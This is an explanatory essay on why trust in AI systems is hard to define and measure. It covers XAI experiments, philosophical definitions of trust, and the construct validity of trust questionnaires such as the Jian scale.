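# Trust in AI systems: why it is hard to define and measure, and whether understanding and task performance can stand in for it

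## Why explanations of AI systems were expected to produce appropriate trust

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude towards a system they depend on when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. For example, a doctor may trust a program that reads scans. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the program's diagnosis. Trust can be too high or too low for a given system. Researchers call trust appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness, which is how far the system will do what people depend on it to do.

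Since the mid-2010s, much of the research on explainable AI (XAI) has aimed at appropriate trust. Researchers build systems that give reasons for their outputs, hoping that people who see the reasons will know when to go along with the system and when to overrule it. Testing this requires measuring trust, which has proved difficult. Researchers disagree about what trust in a machine is, their questionnaires are inconsistent with one another, and people's ratings are a poor guide to their behaviour. Some researchers therefore propose measuring how well people understand a system, or how well person and system do a task together, instead.

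### What an explanation is

An explanation of an AI system is information that helps a person understand why the system produced a particular output (a local explanation) or how it works in general (a global explanation). In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) treat explanation as an interaction because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. For example, a printout of a program's internal settings may be an explanation to an engineer looking for a fault but meaningless to everyone else.

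Many explanations highlight features of the input. For example, when an image classifier, a program that assigns photographs to categories, labels a photograph "cat", a 2017 method called Grad-CAM can calculate which parts of the picture contributed most to the label and colour them in. Colour on the ears and whiskers suggests that the classifier has detected the animal, while colour on the sofa suggests that it has learned to associate sofas with cats and may mislabel a cat in a tree.

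A language model can give reasons for its answers in sentences. For example, a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the model answers no, adding that the contract allows deductions only for damage and that the inspection report lists none. The tenant can check both reasons against the documents. But the model generates the reasons in the same way as it generates the answer, and they may support the answer well without being what led the model to it. Readers' ratings do not show whether the reasons led to the answer. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) describes an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues in which participants rated written rationales for moves in the arcade game Frogger on how understandable they were and how much they resembled something a human might say. A rationale could score highly on both and still misdescribe how a system chose its move.

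### The usual experiment

Researchers usually run similar experiments to test how explanations affect people. Participants work through a series of cases to which the researchers know the right answers. For each case, participants see the system's advice before deciding, and a randomly chosen group also sees an explanation of the advice. If the task and system are otherwise the same for both groups, any difference in their results beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the explanation.

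Researchers can record whether each decision agrees with the system's advice, which is evidence about reliance, and whether the decision is correct, which shows how well the person and system perform together. Neither record measures trust, which is an attitude, so researchers commonly add a questionnaire.

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend two further baselines: the person working alone and the machine working alone. The machine's own score matters because an explanation may help people considerably and they may still do worse than the machine alone, which would be an argument for automating the task. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a design with four groups. One gets full explanations, one gets partial explanations, one gets none, and one uses a standard high-performing system that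 cannot explain itself. The last group serves as another kind of control because the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, so users of an explainable system might gain from its explanations and yet do worse than they would have done with a more accurate, opaque one.

Davis and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Yang and colleagues asked people to identify a tree's species from a picture of a single leaf. The researchers did not test people without the system, because they could not reasonably expect participants to know the answer unaided. People who saw only the system's advice scored about as well as the system alone, and people who also saw explanations scored higher than both.

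Davis and colleagues take the first result as a sign of "overtrust". This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 70 of 100 leaves. A participant who accepts every answer, including the 30 wrong ones, scores 70. So does a participant who corrects ten of the classifier's mistakes but changes ten of its correct answers to wrong ones. Telling these participants apart requires looking at their individual decisions, which would show how they relied on the classifier but only indirectly, if at all, how much they trusted it.

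### From winning acceptance to appropriate trust

The link between explanation and trust is older than today's AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from explicit rules and could display the rules they had applied. When these systems were used in medicine, doctors "weren't willing to accept the expert system's diagnosis on faith" (van Lent and colleagues, 2004, quoted in Hoffman and colleagues), so developers added explanations.

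Recommender systems, which suggest products or films to customers, raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Herlocker and colleagues called them black boxes in 2000 and tested which explanations made people more or less willing to accept a recommendation. Bilgic and Mooney argued in 2005 that users must trust and accept recommendations to benefit from them, and that a system could help by making its reasoning more transparent. Wang and Benbasat, in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, built an online shopping adviser to test whether three types of explanation affected customers' beliefs in its competence, benevolence and integrity. They proposed using explanations to strengthen those beliefs.

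Increasing trust was a sensible aim for someone with a good recommender and a sceptical public. But it is an incomplete test of explanations, because an explanation that makes people accept good and bad recommendations alike will pass. Davis and colleagues trace the emphasis on trust to developers who wanted people to adopt their systems, and they think it persists more from habit than because it is good practice.

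The builders of older AI systems knew how their programs worked and needed explanations only to persuade others. With deep learning, the builders needed explanations too. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet achieved a top-five error rate of 15.3 per cent in a well-known image recognition contest. Zeiler and Fergus wrote soon afterwards that there was "no clear understanding" of why such networks performed so well. Researchers then developed methods for looking inside the networks, such as Grad-CAM, and at first used them mainly to improve their own understanding.

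In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explaining AI systems to their users. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these systems. The word "appropriately" mattered because one intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for further investigation and often raises false alarms. If the analyst only trusts the software more, they will pursue more false alarms. The analyst needs to know which recommendations to pursue, and DARPA wanted explanations to convey the system's strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future.

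According to Davis and colleagues, the announcement brought the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers. They also cite an experiment that shows the problem with the older aim. Participants predicted that a system would be correct in 67.3 per cent of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9 per cent. An explanation that raised their confidence further would have increased this overestimate. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) still allow explanations to persuade users, but only as a result of users understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

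The older aim of increasing trust persisted. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field's surveys, describes the purpose of explainable AI, with reference to DARPA's programme, as "increasing the trust in learned models". Even the programme's own retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, gives the goal in its abstract as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" these systems, without "appropriately" before "trust". This small omission matters because an experiment designed to raise trust and one designed to make it appropriate can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

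### The chain from explanation to trust

In its call, DARPA acknowledged that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was itself a research problem. The agency funded a separate team, which included Hoffman and colleagues, to study the psychology of explanation. Their 2018 report contains a model of how an explanation is supposed to work, and much of the later argument about measurement depends on that model.

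For example, an analyst might use a system that flags videos of people loading trucks. After some instruction, the analyst forms an initial version of what psychologists call a mental model, an understanding of how the system works. The analyst then gains experience with the system and sees its explanations, which repeatedly highlight open tailgates. The analyst revises the mental model to reflect that the system seems to rely on tailgates, so it will probably miss a truck loaded through a side door.

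In the model, the revision goes well only if explanations are both good and satisfying, which are separate properties. Independent researchers judge goodness by criteria such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand. A person can be satisfied with an explanation while having only a patchy or mistaken understanding of the system.

The better mental model should then improve the analyst's work, because the analyst accepts the flags on trucks with tailgates and searches the remaining footage by eye. It should also make the analyst's trust appropriate, high for trucks with tailgates and low for other trucks. Appropriate reliance should follow, although Hoffman and colleagues say only that it "presumably" hinges on appropriate trust.

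They attach four hypotheses about performance to the model:

- Users perform better, alone and jointly with the system, when they receive satisfying explanations.
- Their performance depends on the quality of their mental model, for instance on how correct and complete it is.
- Their performance may depend on their "epistemic trust", roughly their readiness to take the system's outputs as true.
- Their reliance will be appropriate if they have been able to explore the limits of the system's competence.

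These are weaker claims about explanations than one might expect. The third does not specify the direction of an effect, so almost any result would be compatible with it. Only the fourth concerns appropriate reliance, and it makes this conditional on exploration, which the 2023 version describes as experience of how, when and why the system fails. An explanation might help a user explore, but a long series of cases with the correct answers might work as well.

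Explanations were expected to affect trust by shaping the user's mental model, or understanding, of the system. Accounts differ on where joint performance fits. Hoffman and colleagues treat performance and appropriate trust as two results of the mental model. In Gunning and Aha's retelling, the mental model helps or hinders the user's performance, and all of this contributes to appropriate or inappropriate trust. The difference matters when inferring trust from performance. Good results may be a cause of appropriate trust if trust depends on performance, but if the two only share a cause, a user could perform well for an unrelated reason, such as skill at the task, and still trust the system inappropriately.

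Explanations also do not always improve users' mental models. Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can overwhelm users with detail, discourage their questions and reinforce a flawed mental model. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), by one of the programme's development teams, reports that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. *Measures for explainable AI*, the journal version of the 2018 report, calls the original model of the process "deficient" as psychology but keeps it as a guide to where researchers should take measurements.

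### What to measure

In measurement theory, a construct is something, such as trust or intelligence, that researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from answers or behaviour. A measure is a procedure that turns those answers or behaviour into a value, such as a questionnaire score. A proxy is something researchers measure in place of what they want to know.

Appropriate trust is awkward to measure because researchers have to measure both the person's attitude and the system's trustworthiness, then find a way to decide whether the two match. Understanding is also a construct, but tests of it can have right answers. For example, a researcher can ask the analyst which of twenty new videos the system will flag, then run the system to check. The joint performance of the analyst and the system can be measured even more directly, provided the researcher knows which videos actually show people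 loading trucks.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest testing the mental models of ten or twelve participants in detail. If the quality of those models correlates with performance, later studies might measure performance alone instead of laboriously analyzing what each person understands. They caution against assuming this correlation, citing a study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

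Davis and colleagues go further and say most studies of explanations should measure usefulness in a task instead of trust. If trust is so hard to measure, can researchers instead measure the steps that are expected to lead to it?

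## What trust in a machine could mean

Researchers define trust in different ways, and whether they can measure something else in its place depends on the definition. Some definitions concern what a person thinks of a system, and others concern what the person is willing to do. Many philosophers hold that trusting a machine is impossible.

The definitions look alike until one applies them to awkward cases. Consider four people:

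- A student doubts a chatbot's answers but uses it at 2 a.m. because nobody else is available.
- A driver likes the car's autopilot and thinks it drives well, but watches it constantly.
- A clerk follows a program's decisions on benefit claims because a manager has ordered it.
- An accountant has used a tool for so long that it no longer occurs to them that the tool could make a mistake.

The student resembles a real graduate student whom Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* That student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." All four people rely on a machine, but which of them trust it depends on how trust is defined.

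### A willingness to be vulnerable

One of the most influential definitions of trust comes from research on colleagues and managers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle a valuable account already trusts the employee, but takes no risk until handing the account over.

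People differ in their general readiness to trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that trust in a particular party also depends on its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable.

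Much of the article separates trust from things that resemble it. People can cooperate without trust because they have no alternative, or because someone will punish the other party for misbehaving. Being able to predict what someone will do is not enough for trust either. An employee may keep quiet about bad news because they can predict that their manager will punish whoever brings it. A person who trusts must also recognise the risk. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Mayer and colleagues use "confidence" for when a person does not consider the alternatives, such as leaving the house every morning without a weapon.

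By this definition, the student does not trust the chatbot. The student accepts some vulnerability for lack of an alternative, not because they expect the answer to be right. The accountant does not trust the tool either. The accountant has no doubts about it and no longer recognises a risk, and Luhmann calls this confidence rather than trust.

The driver is harder to classify. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking a risk. In their model, however, a person takes a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The driver may trust the autopilot moderately and still think it too dangerous to look away at motorway speed. The clerk's obedience doesn't show whether they trust the program, because they would follow it even if they despised it.

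Under this definition, the trusted party must also be "perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". A farmer who plants crops in the hope of rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. People can therefore trust a machine in this sense only if they see it as having a will of its own, which seems more likely with a chatbot than with a program that ranks benefit claims.

### An attitude towards the system

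*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. Lee and See quote Mayer and colleagues' definition without the condition about volition, but they define trust themselves as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. An agent can be any person or machine that acts on someone else's behalf.

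Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver believes that the autopilot keeps to its lane, forms a favourable attitude to it, intends to use it on the motorway, and switches it on. Other factors can intervene at each step. A tired driver may intend to use an autopilot that they think poorly of, and a driver who thinks well of it may have no time to engage it. Lee and See therefore object to calling the intention or the behaviour "trust", because this would mix the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence, and other factors.

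In their account, the attitude draws on three kinds of information about a machine:

- Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it does it.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. The match is close for performance but looser for purpose. A driver who learns that the designers built the autopilot for motorways knows where to use it, which is different from knowing that someone wishes the driver well. Lee and See acknowledge that automation "lacks intentionality", although it embodies its designers' intentions and people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

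Under this definition, the driver trusts the autopilot but watches constantly for some other reason, such as the perceived danger or a legal duty to supervise. The student relies on the chatbot despite having little trust in it. The clerk's attitude is again unknown.

The accountant now counts as trusting the tool, because trust requires the situation to involve uncertainty but doesn't require the person to be thinking about that uncertainty. Lee and See even expect trust to reduce attention. People may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, and their trust may then continue to grow despite occasional faults. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. This kind of attitude still counts as trust, though it can greatly exceed what the machine's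 performance justifies.

### Weighing the attitude against the risk

In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to reconcile two definitions of trust. They read Lee and See as defining an attitude and Mayer and colleagues as defining an intention, and propose that people weigh the attitude against perceived risk to form the intention. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention.

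Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose navigation system suggests leaving the motorway. The commuter has some idea of what will happen on the suggested route, such as an early arrival or a long wait behind everyone else who took it. This is the system's perceived trustworthiness. The commuter also has some idea of what will happen on the usual route, which they call the perceived risk. If the suggested route looks better, the commuter intends to follow it. So two people with the same opinion of a navigation system can make different decisions if only one of them knows the city.

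This is a useful account of why attitudes and decisions differ, but it fits Lee and See better than Mayer and colleagues. In Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity produce the willingness to be vulnerable. The person then compares this willingness with the perceived risk and acts on the result. Wisniewski and colleagues quote the passage about this comparison but insert "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust", which moves the comparison one step earlier. Mayer and colleagues also describe the willingness as an attitude, so they do not really draw a sharp line between attitude and intention.

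"Perceived risk" also means different things in the two accounts. Mayer and colleagues use the term for the risk of the trusting action, apart from anything to do with the other party, and a person who perceives more of this risk is less likely to act. Wisniewski and colleagues use it for what a person expects to happen without the system, and the worse this looks, the more likely the person is to use the system.

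The student decides to use the chatbot because an unfinished assignment looks worse than a doubtful answer. In Wisniewski and colleagues' terms, the student trusts it. But Mayer and colleagues give the lack of an alternative as a reason someone might go along with another party *without* trust.

The accountant trusts the tool because of an expectation of doing better with it than without it. The driver is willing to let the autopilot steer but not to leave it unwatched. Wisniewski and colleagues treat the decision to trust as a yes or a no, so whether the driver trusts the autopilot depends on which of these decisions is meant. They would not draw a conclusion from the clerk's use of the program before accounting for outside pressures such as the manager's order.

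Trust may also not have a single place in the sequence. In *Trust*, a published lecture, the philosopher Annette Baier says that attempts to sort mental phenomena into thought, feeling and will fail with trust. If trust is any of these, she says, it is all three at once.

### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Most philosophers start by distinguishing trust from mere reliance. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and may rely on other people's fear of the new security guards to deter further poisoning, even though they no longer trust those people. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, and so accepting that they could harm you while not expecting them to.

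Reliance and trust fail in different ways. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained that he had let them down. Trust, however, leaves people open to betrayal, and philosophers since Baier have generally treated this possibility as the sign that trust is present. Unlike Mayer and colleagues, Baier allows trust to be unconscious.

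Others have kept the contrast but replaced goodwill. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. For Russell Hardin, a political scientist, trust is a belief about the other person's interests. I trust you with something if I think you have reason of your own to take my interests in it seriously, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. It isn't enough for our interests to coincide by luck, as when Kant's walk suited his neighbours although he didn't take it for their sake.

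Katherine Hawley defined trust without reference to motives. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who comes to rely on the leftovers. If the person eats the whole lunch one day, the colleague has no grounds for feeling betrayed, because the person never committed to sharing it.

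On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and not to rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, both trust and distrust are out of place. So if a chatbot has no commitments, a student who says "I distrust this thing" is using the wrong word for the belief that it often makes mistakes.

By these standards, none of the four people trusts a machine, assuming none of them believes it has goodwill, interests or commitments. They might trust the people responsible for it. The driver may think the carmaker has taken safety seriously because it wants to keep its customers, which is close to what Hardin meant by trust.

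### Putting doubts out of mind

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that these accounts describe one form of trust and overlook another, in which we rely on something while setting aside the question of whether it is reliable. Climbers who trust a rope, for example, do not keep wondering whether it will hold. Because this attitude is a general disposition not to question, it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

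The clearest example is the ground, which people usually walk on while thinking of other things. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground just as much, but tests every step, and so does not trust it. If the ground gives way, the wary walker is only disappointed, while the walker who trusted it is shocked, and Nguyen thinks this shock is a kind of feeling of betrayal. It resembles what people feel when their memory or their hands fail them, because a person who stops questioning a thing has in effect made it part of their own functioning.

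Nguyen supports this with examples of everyday usage, including a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges and accounts by earthquake survivors who could no longer trust the ground. Nguyen admits that philosophers who work on trust tend to find such expressions bizarre. Examples of usage cannot show that people react to a fall in the same way as to a friend's disloyalty, but Nguyen claims only that the two reactions are related. The difference between the two walkers is real whether or not we call it a difference in trust.

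In this sense, the accountant is a clear example of someone who trusts. The driver thinks well of the autopilot but does not trust it, because they never take their eyes off it, and the student does not trust the chatbot either. The clerk may or may not trust. A clerk who obeys while suspecting every decision is like the walker in the muddy field, but the suspicion may wear off after some years under the same order.

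### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The philosophers' contrast has become part of an argument about policy. An expert group appointed by the European Commission took the position that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects that this is to treat a machine as if it were a person. The argument of *In AI We Trust* works by elimination:

1. On affective accounts of trust, the trusted party must have emotive states, such as goodwill.
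2. On normative accounts, it must be possible to hold the trusted party responsible for its actions.
3. AI has no emotive states, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.
4. On rational accounts, which ask roughly for a well-founded expectation that the other party will perform, AI does meet the requirements. But this is reliance and not trust.
5. So people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

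The argument by elimination works only if it covers every kind of trust, and it does not obviously cover Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. That attitude requires neither emotions nor responsibility, so the premise that AI lacks them does not rule it out. It is also more than a prediction of good performance, since a person can predict that a rope will hold and still keep checking it. Defenders of the argument would have to say that Nguyen's attitude is another form of reliance. They could, but they would need a reason beyond the fact that its object is a thing.

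The premise about goodwill is weak on its own, because O'Neill's patient is a counterexample. The premise about responsibility is stronger, and the usual reply to it is that people are responsible for the machine even if the machine itself is not responsible. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's version of this reply, which holds that the betrayal I feel when my phone fails is really directed at its manufacturer.

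Nguyen has two objections to Goldberg. The first is that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions. The second is that the makers of machine learning systems often do not understand how their products work, so trusting the makers does not settle whether to trust the product. Trusting a company raises a further difficulty. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. In any case, Goldberg's reply concedes much of what Ryan wants, since one of Ryan's reasons for not calling AI trustworthy is that doing so diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

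The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and the disagreement there is partly verbal, because philosophers and engineers use "reliance" differently. Lee and See mean a behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot. Philosophers also count the expectation behind it, as when Kant's neighbours expected him to appear on time. So Ryan's conclusion that people merely rely on AI still allows for an attitude towards it. The driver expects the autopilot to perform well, while the student expects little of the chatbot. That difference exists whether or not it counts as trust, and it is most of what Lee and See were trying to define.

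In the psychology paper *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) accept that trusting AI may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake, but argue that people do it anyway. They cite a preprint in which participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. People also judge AI on more than its competence. Autonomous weapons could in principle be more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider such weapons less moral.

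This evidence does not refute Ryan's claim about whether AI is a proper object of trust, because people can have an attitude towards something that does not merit it, as when someone is angry with a printer. But the evidence does matter for measurement. If some users believe a chatbot means well, they have the attitude Baier described, and a researcher can study that attitude even if the belief is false.

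Trust in a machine may not be quite the same as trust in a person, so findings about trust between people may apply to machines only in part. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller took over for everyone, but some participants believed they were delegating to a human operator. In both groups, trust dropped quickly when the pump's performance declined. But participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected delegation only when they thought they were dealing with a human, and trust was more closely related to delegation when they knew they were dealing with a machine.

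### What a study of trust may be about

Three of the four people trust a machine under some definitions but not, or not clearly, under others. The fourth, the clerk, does not clearly trust one under any definition.

| What trust is | Student who doubts the chatbot | Driver who watches the autopilot | Clerk under orders | Accountant who no longer thinks of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer and colleagues) | No | Perhaps, to a degree | Cannot tell | No |
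| Attitude (Lee and See) | No | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Intention, after weighing the attitude against risk (Wisniewski and colleagues) | Yes | Yes to steering, no to leaving it unwatched | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Reliance on goodwill, interests or commitments (Baier, Hardin, Hawley) | No | No | No | No |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | No | No | Only if the clerk has stopped questioning | Yes |

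These disagreements affect how one interprets study results. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI system, and thought aloud as they chose. Some explanations contained deliberate errors. The students first saw the explanations without source labels, and later with labels that were sometimes accurate and sometimes swapped.

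The students said they trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and had taught it before, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI but used it often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on judgements of competence while reliance depends on social factors, and that the two may be independent.

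Eight interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is, and the researchers asked students about their habits without observing them. The interviews do show that people can say they rely on a system they doubt and give sensible reasons for it. That is hard to describe if "trust" means both a person's opinion of a system and their use of it.

Even so, half of the finding depends on how trust is defined. Pal and colleagues define it as an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable, and include in it beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity. The students mainly praised the teaching assistants' competence. Mayer and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which a potential mentor has great ability and known integrity but no particular attachment to an employee. They doubt that the employee would trust this mentor enough to reveal mistakes. A student who hides their confusion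 from a teaching assistant is likewise unwilling to be vulnerable. By Pal and colleagues' definition, the students may have had little trust in the teaching assistants, and their reluctance to ask would be unsurprising.

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that researchers commonly did not build a definition of trust into their experiments. Some of the experiments may therefore have measured something other than trust, and their results are hard to compare. For instance, Mayer and colleagues' definition and Lee and See's both require vulnerability, and a participant who loses nothing by accepting wrong advice is not vulnerable. An experiment with such participants does not measure trust under either definition, whatever they write on a questionnaire.

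The unquestioning attitude is hard to measure by asking about it. When a researcher asks the accountant how reliable the tool is, the accountant has to consider a question they had stopped asking. Their answer may be a better guide to what they think on reflection than to their attitude while working.

Suppose two teams test the same explanation of an autopilot, which shows drivers how well the autopilot handles most roads and where it tends to fail. Drivers who see the explanation think better of the autopilot but watch it more closely at junctions. One team uses a questionnaire to measure drivers' opinion of the autopilot and reports that the explanation increased trust, while the other records how often drivers look away from the road and reports that it reduced trust. The teams can reach these opposite conclusions even if their drivers reacted in the same way.

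## What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with a questionnaire, also called a scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on the subject use one. The most common is a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, long before today's chatbots and self-driving cars. Several teams have since tested whether it measures trust in AI, with mixed results.

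### How answers become a score

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I can trust the system".

To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust. Someone who rates their wariness at 6 gets a 2 for that item. The score is then the average of all twelve numbers:

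score = (sum of the seven trust answers + sum of the five reversed distrust answers) / 12

Some researchers reverse the scores on the distrust questions and average them with the trust scores. This treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so a one-point drop in distrust counts the same as a one-point rise in trust. Other researchers leave the distrust scores as they are and report separate averages for trust and distrust.

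### Where the twelve items came from

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires rested on researchers' own theories of trust, so they started from ordinary words. Their report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describes the work behind the published scale. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. The researchers then added and removed words, leaving 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, some thinking of people, some of automated systems, and some of trust in general. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among the 30 most relevant words, 435 pairs in all, such as "love" and "sneaky".

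The researchers sorted these words into twelve groups by similarity and wrote one statement for each group. For instance, the statement that the system is reliable stands for a group that includes reliability, honesty, friendship and love.

No one rated an actual machine at any stage of the scale's development. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and left its validation to later experiments. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's online database of scales (2025) judged that its development followed six of thirteen good practices. They found no definition of trust in the original paper, no test of reliability or validity, and no clear sign that anyone had tested the statements and not only the words.

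Jian and colleagues also relied on the words when they decided to put trust and distrust on a single scale. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (in perfectly opposite directions). For automated systems, the correlation between a word's average closeness to trust and its average closeness to distrust was −.95, and they concluded that the two are opposites.

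Trust and distrust are opposites in meaning, but a person might still feel both towards the same system, just as someone can both love and hate a brother. Researchers have to ask people about a particular system to find out whether those who trust it a lot also distrust it very little.

### What it takes to validate a scale

Researchers can't check a trust questionnaire against a known amount of trust, the way a shopkeeper checks a scale with a known weight. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to test a measure without such a standard. Researchers start with a theory of how the construct relates to other things, use it to make predictions about the scores, and test them. For example, if a questionnaire measures trust in a machine, scores should fall when the machine fails.

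Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. No single result establishes it, and a failed prediction is ambiguous. The scale may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have had a flaw. Researchers therefore collect several kinds of evidence:

- Reliability is consistency. A reliable scale gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, and its items agree with one another.
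- Factor structure is the pattern in which items group together. It should match the number of things the scale is supposed to measure.
- Convergent validity means that scores correlate with measures of related things. Researchers also look for divergent validity, which means that scores correlate weakly with measures of different things.
- Criterion validity means that scores correspond to something outside the scale that should go with the construct, such as the quality of the system or a person's later use of it.

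Reliability is the easiest of these to show. Most researchers report Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the average correlation between them. If all items vary equally, then for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers commonly count alpha values above .80 as good, but a high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has two groups of six items, and the items correlate at .8 within each group and at zero across groups. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is then .36, and alpha is .87, which counts as good even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things.

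### One factor or two

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain why answers to some items rise and fall together. Each item has a loading, which measures how closely its answers follow a factor. If a single factor explains the correlations among all the items, two items with loadings of .8 and .9 should correlate at .8 × .9 = .72. If the two items belong to different factors that correlate at −.5, they should correlate at .8 × .9 × −.5 = −.36. In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers choose a model in advance and measure how far its predicted correlations are from those in the data.

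Scharowski and colleagues did this for the Jian scale with 1,485 people in the United States, replacing "system" with "AI" in the items. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and rated the AI after each. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow for a pedestrian.

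| Measure of fit | Wanted | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA: misfit, allowing for the model's complexity | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR: typical gap between predicted and observed correlations | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI: improvement on a model in which all items are unrelated | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The model with one factor missed all three thresholds. The model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit better and met two of them, but its RMSEA was still well above the limit. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate trust and distrust scores and never to average all twelve items.

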